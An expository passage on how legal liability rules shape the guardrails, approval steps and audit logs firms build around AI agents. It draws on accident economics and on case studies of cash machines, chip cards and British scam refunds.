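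A board therefore doesn't need to know about every payment rule, but someone must report to it on the risks most important to the business. At a company that moves clients' money, those risks probably include an agent that can send the money to the wrong person. A claim against the directors of a manufacturer that loses $100,000 a month on its own supplier payments would be much weaker. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on mortgage investments, a Delaware court distinguished failing to oversee legal compliance from misjudging a business risk, and was very reluctant to hold directors liable for such misjudgments.

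### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework covers agents much more specifically but carries no sanction of its own. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions even though compliance is voluntary. A claimant could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

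IMDA recommends dividing work among executives, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The firm should record when the agent acts for a particular person, and that person shouldn't be able to give it more access than they have. For example, an accounts employee who can pay up to $5,000 could not authorise an agent to pay $12,000.

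Two of the three choices for an agent's identity could allow the problem in the payment company. If an agent answers to another agent or to a department, someone still has to find the person in charge. The company should trace each identity to a named person, even though the framework doesn't require this.

IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. It says a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but a low rate is weak evidence of this when nearly all requests are correct, as in the payment example. More usefully, IMDA advises that the system should refuse an action by default when the approver can't be reached.

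### What the record of one payment should hold

Naming owners helps a firm decide whom to ask, but an owner may not remember one payment among 10,000. Ferguson of the FTC said audit trails show what really happened. For the forged invoice, a useful trail would contain the following.

| Record | What it contains | What a court could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Who told the agent to pay, in what words and with what authority | Whose act was the payment, and was it part of the agent's task? |
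| Model version | The model, the builder's instructions and the available tools | Had someone changed the agent before the error? |
| Proposal | The invoice as the model received it, and the exact tool call | Where did the false account number come from? |
| Facts tested | The data that the rule used, including any account number in the supplier records at that time | Did the check compare the right things? |
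| Rule version and result | The rule, its owner, its last change and the engine's answer | Did the engine make a mistake, or was the rule inadequate? |
| Approval | The approver's name, an image of her screen, how long the request was open and her answer | Did she have a fair chance to notice? |
| Action taken | The bank's confirmation of the account, amount and time | Did this payment cause the loss? |

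The company has to save the proposal, because rerunning the model may not reproduce it. It also needs the bank's confirmation, because the policy engine records only its own decisions.

If the approval record shows that the request was open for two seconds, the approver almost certainly didn't compare account numbers. Ten minutes is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone. A screenshot can matter more than the time if it shows that the account number was missing.

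These records often sit with different firms, so they need a common reference number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls the linked records "decision–action lineage". They run from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The deployer should secure access to its suppliers' records by contract before it needs them. IMDA recommends asking suppliers to log tool calls and access, and ensuring that nobody can delete the record of a failure. Preventing deletion is especially important when the person who owns a rule also administers its logs. Some firms may still prefer not to create such detailed evidence against themselves.

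### What the AI Act requires firms to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its sale and while it is in use. Under the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), this duty starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's oversight duties. Article 12 doesn't cover the payment agent, so the company would keep these records for its own protection.

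For most high-risk systems, the Act gives these purposes but no list of required data, as the appliedAI Institute notes. The exception is for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include at least:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database against which the system checked its input;
- the input that produced a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

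For the payment agent, the equivalents would be the time of the payment, the supplier records, the invoice and the approver's name. A court could then establish who approved the payment and what data the system used. But this minimum doesn't include the model version, the rule version or what the approver saw, so the court might still not know whether the rule was inadequate or the screen was misleading.

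The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but claimants usually have much longer to sue. Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person has three years from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. In England, the limit for most contract claims is six years from the breach. A firm that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but, when a claim arrives, have no record of what its approver saw.

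## How liability rules change the guardrails firms build

A firm chooses its guardrails before anything has gone wrong, when a lawsuit is only one of many possible costs. The more of the harm it expects to pay for, the more reason it has to prevent that harm. If it expects clients, a vendor or an employee to bear the loss, it may find it cheaper to strengthen its legal position than to improve its software.

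### The economic model of accidents

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, starts with a single injurer who spends *x* on care. An accident happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, and does harm *h*. Society's total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident does 100 of harm. The last two columns below extend it to an injurer who pays for only half the harm.

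| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Injurer's cost if it always pays half | Injurer's cost if it pays half only when careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. It costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm, whereas high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. An injurer who pays for all the harm chooses moderate care, because their total cost is the same as society's. If they always pay for only half the harm, they take no care, because their expected total cost is 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care.

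A decision chain has several parties. Suppose party *i* spends *x*ᵢ and bears a share *s*ᵢ of the expected harm *H*(*x*), which depends on what everyone spends. It minimises

*x*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ*H*(*x*),

while society's best choice minimises everyone's spending plus *H*(*x*). The party keeps spending until another dollar reduces its own share of the harm by exactly one dollar:

−*s*ᵢ ∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = 1, or −∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ.

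Society would want each party to keep spending on care until another dollar prevents only $1 of harm (−∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = 1). A party that bears half the loss stops when another dollar would still prevent $2 of harm, because only $1 of that saving is its own. A party that bears a fifth stops when another dollar would prevent $5. If each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before, both parties spend too little on care.

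Dividing a loss more fairly does not give each party the full incentive to prevent it, because each party that shares the loss bears only part of it.

### The $30,000 rule again

Suppose the payment company pays invoices for its clients, and their contract splits the loss from wrong payments equally. The tighter rule described earlier costs the company $30,000 a month and reduces the total monthly loss from $100,000 to $50,000. If the company bore the whole loss, it would adopt the rule and gain $20,000 a month. Because it bears only half, the rule would save it $25,000, which is less than the rule costs. It therefore leaves the rule out, and the company and its clients together are $20,000 a month worse off. The company would gain from adopting the rule only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

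That calculation assumes the approver still stops half of the wrong payments that reach her. But with the tighter rule, only about one in 491 of the requests she sees is wrong, instead of one in 246, and people miss rare errors more often. She may also trust the new rule and check less carefully. If she stops only 30%, 14 of the 20 wrong payments that reach her go out.

| Approver stops | Wrong payments made | Monthly loss | Saving from the rule | Gain to a firm bearing all the loss | Gain to a firm bearing half |
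|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| 30% | 14 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 | −$15,000 |

A firm that bears the whole loss now only breaks even on the rule. The approver prevents $30,000 of losses a month instead of $100,000, so the firm may wonder whether it still needs her. The 30% figure is invented, and a firm would have to plant errors before and after the change to measure how much its own approver relaxes.

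### What a negligence standard can correct

Under a negligence rule, a party that takes enough care pays nothing for any harm that still occurs. In the last column of Shavell's extended example, moderate care costs the injurer 3 and carelessness costs it 7.5. The injurer therefore takes moderate care, even though it would pay only half the harm if it were careless.

The same happens with the payments if a court would expect the company to have the tighter rule. Suppose a company without the rule pays half of the $100,000, and a company with it pays none of the remaining loss. Buying the rule then costs $30,000 and saves the company $50,000. A standard like this can give several firms the right incentive at once, provided the court sets each firm's standard correctly.

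Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that under negligence the court must work out the best level of care and observe what the injurer did, whereas under strict liability it only needs to observe the harm. Courts also rarely ask whether a firm should have done less of a risky activity. Even with the tighter rule, the payment company's clients lose $50,000 on every 10,000 payments, or $5 each. Under negligence, if the agent saves the company $2 per payment compared with a clerk who makes no errors, the company will use the agent, although the clients lose more than it gains.

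### When the firm cannot pay

The correction fails if the injurer cannot pay, or is *judgment-proof*, as economists call it. If the injurer in Shavell's example is liable for the whole 100 when careless but owns only 15, carelessness costs it 2.25 on average (15% of 15), less than the 3 that moderate care costs. The negligence standard makes moderate care worthwhile only if the injurer owns more than 20. Under strict liability, it would need to own more than 60, because it would gain less from taking care if it had to pay for accidents even when careful.

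A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, so liability gives it less reason to take care. A small application builder with little money is an obvious example, but a large firm can be judgment-proof too if one error could do more harm than the firm is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability. It favours compulsory insurance as a remedy, because a firm with nothing to lose has no reason to buy cover voluntarily. The remedy depends on the insurer charging careless firms more, which is difficult for small AI deployments.

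Shavell also suggests making someone with more money than the injurer liable, provided they can control the injurer. Employers' liability for their staff does this. The approver could never repay $100,000 a month, but her employer can, and it also sets her workload.

A contractual cap weakens incentives much as insolvency does. If a vendor's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and the vendor's liability is capped at $60,000, the vendor expects to pay at most $1,200 a year. A $5,000 safeguard that halved the risk would save the customer about $10,000 and the vendor $600.

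The customer could solve this by paying the vendor to add the safeguard. In Shavell's model, buyers who know the risks will pay more for a safer product, so vendors add safeguards even without liability. Business customers can judge risk better than consumers, but a deployer may struggle to tell how much a developer's extra safety training has reduced errors on the deployer's invoices.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this kind of bargaining between one supplier of a language model and several competing firms. The supplier invests in safety, and the firms negotiate fees with it, then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the supplier still has a reason to invest because a safer model earns higher fees. It may invest too little because it does not collect the full benefit, while competition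 generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise their industry's profit.

When Tsoy makes the supplier liable as well, the results are similar, presumably because fees adjust. This seriously challenges the idea that moving liability to developers will by itself change their AI models. But Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic accidents, and it concerns firms that can bargain, unlike a scalded tenant, who cannot negotiate the price of the landlord's agent.

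### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

The best-known evidence that liability affects security comes from cash machines. In the 1980s and early 1990s, customers in the United States and Britain complained of withdrawals they had not made. In 1980 a New York court rejected Citibank's position that its records had to be right. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, describes the American rule that followed, which required the bank to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. British banks usually told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card.

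British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would lead to a huge number of false claims. In the United States, such claims cost each bank only about $15,000 a year.

Anderson found that American banks bought less security equipment than British banks, even though the American banks paid for the fraud. British banks used special tamper-resistant hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. He concluded that the real purpose of the British hardware was "due diligence rather than security", because a bank could point to it when disputing a claim. Much of the hardware also addressed the wrong danger, since Anderson had found in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that most of the frauds came from errors in implementation and management.

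The British banks also had little reason to investigate disputed withdrawals. A policeman, John Munden, complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, and his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had investigated none of its 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The manager who testified that the system was sound had written it twenty years earlier. Munden was convicted but won his appeal in 1996.

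In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson writes that customers in Norway and the Netherlands also had to prove the bank wrong. He says banks in countries with this rule became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less.

The comparison is an imperfect test of the theory because it covers only a handful of countries, which differed in other ways, and lacks fraud rates from before and after a change in the law. Anderson knew the British cases from advising in disputes, and disputed withdrawals are not a random sample of all withdrawals. The banks' behavior is better evidence than the difference in fraud. A bank that could blame its customers bought equipment that was useful in court and did not investigate their complaints.

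Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, applies the same idea to crimes reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually are not. *Business email compromise*, in which criminals trick firms into paying fake invoices, accounted for $2.9 billion of the larger figure, or about $137,000 per report. Moore thinks banks could prevent these losses more cheaply than their customers could, because banks see suspicious patterns across many accounts.

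He may be right, but the eighteenfold gap does not measure the effect of liability. A cardholder whose bank has refunded her has little reason to report the loss to the FBI, so the smaller figure is probably too low. The kinds of fraud that banks are liable for may also be the easiest to control. A fake investment scheme paid in cryptocurrency would be hard for a bank to stop even if the law made the bank cover the loss.

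### The American card shift of 2015

A chip makes a payment card much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe does, but shops had to buy new terminals to read it. In the United States, the bank that issued a card paid for counterfeit fraud until 1 October 2015. From that date, the card networks made a shop without a chip terminal bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card there. The bank still paid if both it and the shop had adopted the chip, or if neither had.

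Shops did buy the terminals. Visa (2019) reports that American merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that chip transactions grew from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Liability was not the only cause, because the networks announced the shift years in advance and banks issued new cards at the same time. But most shops had little other reason to replace working terminals.

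The effect on fraud is much less clear. Visa says counterfeit losses fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had upgraded, and by 62% at all merchants. Hayashi calculated counterfeit fraud losses per $100 of in-person debit card spending. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, they fell from 9.0 cents in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. On the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines, they rose from 3.2 cents to 4.4, then fell to 1.7.

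Both sets of figures can be correct. Visa counted dollars of fraud on its own cards, including credit cards, until early 2019, while Hayashi used debit card data through 2021. Fraud also looks lower in a sample of upgraded merchants, because criminals could take their counterfeit cards to shops that had not upgraded. Hayashi suspects that criminals later got around the chip by copying the stripe onto a counterfeit card and damaging its chip, so that the terminal fell back to reading the stripe.

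A chip also does little against someone who steals the card itself. Most American chip cards used a signature instead of a PIN, and in 2018 the networks dropped the signature requirement too. Losses from lost and stolen cards on the larger networks almost tripled, from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021. Shops had bought the equipment that freed them from liability for counterfeits, but it did little to prevent this other kind of fraud. A law that excused any deployer with a policy engine from liability might similarly lead many firms to buy one without ensuring that anybody wrote good rules for it.

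Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in online fraud, although many people had expected the fraud to move online, as it had in other countries. On the larger networks, online debit fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the new rule could have had much effect, and by less than 2 cents in the following two years. Someone who looked only at the years after 2015 could blame the rule for a trend that had begun earlier.

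Online payments also show that firms don't always adopt a safeguard that would relieve them of liability. American shops can pass online fraud losses to the bank by having customers confirm their identity through a system called 3D Secure, but Hayashi says adoption has remained limited. The likely reason is that the extra step drives some customers away, and a shop may lose more from abandoned purchases than from fraud.

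### Britain's scam refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who send a domestic bank transfer because a fraudster tricked them. The customer's bank pays the refund, then collects half of it from the firm that received the transfer. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim and protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

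Many large banks had been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019, usually with little contribution from the receiving bank. The new rule therefore raised the receiving bank's share from almost nothing to half. That bank is well placed to notice when a new account takes in money from strangers and immediately passes it on. In the model, however, a bank that bears half the loss has only half the incentive to prevent it, so a sending bank that used to refund everything now has less reason to prevent scams.

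According to the trade association UK Finance, losses from these scams fell from £583 million in 2021 to £485 million in 2022, £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. The rule cannot explain most of that decline, because it was in force only for the last twelve weeks of 2024. Losses then rose about 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. This increase does not show that the rule failed, since criminals change their methods and nobody knows what the losses would have been without it.

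The effect on compensation is clearer. The payments regulator reported that victims recovered 86% of the money lost in covered cases during the rule's first three months. The payment company would probably not benefit from the rule if its own agent paid a fraudster, because the company is too large.

### What nobody has measured about AI

No published study appears to show that a change in liability has altered the guardrails on AI agents. The evidence from banks and shops supports the general theory, but it may not carry over to agents, because a chip terminal is a single device that either works or doesn't, while a deployer can adjust dozens of rules and an approver's workload.

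California's ban on blaming autonomous AI has been in force only since January 2026, and it covers developers, builders and deployers alike, so the state has no similar group for comparison. The EU's product liability directive allows a better test of whether liability changes guardrails, because it covers injuries to individuals but not purely business losses. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. If liability does change guardrails, consumer agents in Europe should gain temperature limits and safer crash settings faster than comparable office agents. Researchers would need records of the settings from before the change, and vendors hold most of those.

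### Features that answer a legal rule

Firms build some guardrails partly to qualify for a legal exemption. In the United States, software that recommends a treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

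The exemption from device regulation gives a builder a reason to keep a clinician in the decision chain. It would not apply if the builder's agent prescribed a drug by itself. If the agent suggests the drug to a doctor and shows its reasons, the builder may avoid the cost of regulation. Showing the reasons is useful, but the builder doesn't have to prove that doctors read them or catch wrong suggestions. Green's criticism of human oversight fits this case well, because the reviewer's presence makes the software acceptable without evidence that the review works.

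The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption from its device rules, because a doctor in a hurry cannot review the software's reasoning. In January 2026, the agency loosened its guidance and said it would not enforce those rules against some software that offers only one recommendation, although a single recommendation is easier to follow without thinking than a list of options.

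Confirmation screens can also serve a legal purpose by reducing the risk that a shopper cancels a purchase under the American rule on human errors. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits among the ways providers manage this risk, and says this is one reason many shopping agents still don't operate entirely on their own.

A purchase limit would have blocked the $450 coffee machine order, while a confirmation screen gives the shopper a chance to stop it herself. But if she clicks without noticing the price, she loses her best argument for cancelling. Providers also have commercial reasons for both features, since customers dislike surprise purchases, so it is hard to say how much of the design is due to the law.

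The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* may influence where firms run their agents, because it depended on the customer's own browser contacting Amazon. WSGR concludes that operators of AI agents should avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents use.

A developer that follows this advice will run more of the agent on the customer's device, possibly in a browser already logged in to her email and bank accounts. That can give the agent more access than it needs. The developer can still check each instruction on its own servers before sending it to the browser, as long as the agent has no other way to act. But the advice responds to a rule about intrusion, and following it does not make the agent better at buying the right coffee machine. It is not yet known whether developers have changed their products because of the ruling.

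### Approvals that move the blame

Anderson describes software firms that made clients sign off every small change to a specification. The signatures helped control changes, but he says their main use was to make it harder for the client to sue. He expected company managers to buy just enough security to avoid blame, and to ask the auditors for guidance so that the auditors would share responsibility if the security failed.

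An approval button can also weaken a firm's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose an application builder expects to bear 40% of the payment company's losses, and can prevent $50,000 of them each month by spending $15,000 on a clearer screen. The screen saves the builder $20,000, so it is worth building. Now suppose the builder instead adds a box that the approver must tick to state that she has checked the bank details. The box prevents no wrong payments, but if courts respond to it by reducing the builder's share to 20%, the clearer screen would save the builder only $10,000, which is less than it costs.

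The jury partly determines how far the tick box would shift the blame in court. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies mock jurors' judgments about harm involving generative AI. About a third of participants assigned some blame to the AI system itself in at least one case. Since an AI system can't pay, someone else has to take over its share. In the study, blame shifted from the AI to its user or the victim at a rate of 73% in absolute terms and 27% after proportional rescaling.

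In the model, this leakage reduces the share that developers and deployers expect to pay, which gives them less reason to take care. The study proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users, and acknowledges that this might slow deployment.

### Blocking too much

A firm that is unsure what a court will require may take more care than is worthwhile. Shavell illustrates this with a variation on his example in which high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance of an accident. The court misjudges the injurer's care by one level 33% of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. The injurer's expected costs are then:

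- no care: 0.62 × 0.15 × 100 = 9.3
- moderate care: 3 + 0.33 × 0.10 × 100 = 6.3
- high care: 5 + 0.05 × 0.09 × 100 = 5.45

The injurer pays for high care to protect itself against an unfair verdict, although moderate care is still better for society. The result depends on the numbers, and a court that mostly erred in the injurer's favour would encourage too little care instead.

The payment company has a further reason to block too much if others bear the cost of its false alarms. If the suppliers bear the $24,500 a month that the tighter rule's false alarms could cost, a company that bears all the losses from wrong payments still adopts the rule, even though it costs $4,500 more than it saves when the suppliers' losses are included.

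Competition, by contrast, encourages firms to loosen guardrails. Suppliers complain when checks delay their payments, and users who tire of approval prompts switch them off, as the landlord switched off the pressure limit. A developer whose agent refuses too many harmless requests may lose customers long before a court considers whether the agent was too cautious.

Uncertainty also affects which precautions a firm takes. Shavell describes a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because a court can verify it. A deployer can easily show a judge a spending limit or a confirmation screen. It is harder to prove that an approver had enough time and felt free to refuse, so a firm worried about lawsuits may spend too much on confirmation screens and too little on staff. This is a prediction from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested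 it on AI agents.

### Records that can be used against the firm

A detailed audit trail can be used to defend a careful firm or to prove that a firm was careless. A company that plants errors in its payment queue may find that its approver stops only 30% of them. If it then decides that another employee would cost too much, the test result is good evidence that it knew about the problem. Shavell points out that safety research poses a similar difficulty, because starting an investigation can create evidence that the firm had a chance to reduce the risk.

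*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects insurers and their customers to respond to AI incidents as they sometimes have to cyber incidents, by choosing lawyers over safety engineers and burying the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Lawyers may direct an investigation themselves to try to keep it confidential, but that does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. After such a ruling, a cautious firm may ask its consultant not to put findings in writing.

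American evidence law protects repairs more than records. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence or a product defect, and it would apply to Railway's repair after the PocketOS deletion.

The protection has gaps that matter for software:

- It covers only measures taken after the harm in question. A check added in June is admissible in a claim about a July payment.
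- Many federal courts do not extend it to the internal report that identified the fault.
- State rules vary. California's version does not protect manufacturers against strict product liability claims.

An agent may change every week, so the best example of a safer design is often the next version. But a claimant's expert may have to write her own guardrail rule and run it on the recorded request instead of relying on the company's improved rule.

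The repair has more legal protection than the report, so a company has an incentive to fix the fault quickly and write down as little as possible about why. The affected clients may benefit, but other deployers with the same fault learn nothing from it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends disclosure requirements and a government database where firms could report incidents anonymously. It also favours clearer statutory liability, but warns against granting firms blanket immunity in return for certification.

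An American firm that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for deleting logs. That duty does not generally require the firm to create logs in the first place. A rule like Yao's, which lets a court draw conclusions against the firm that controlled the logging, would also apply to a company that chose never to record what its approver saw.
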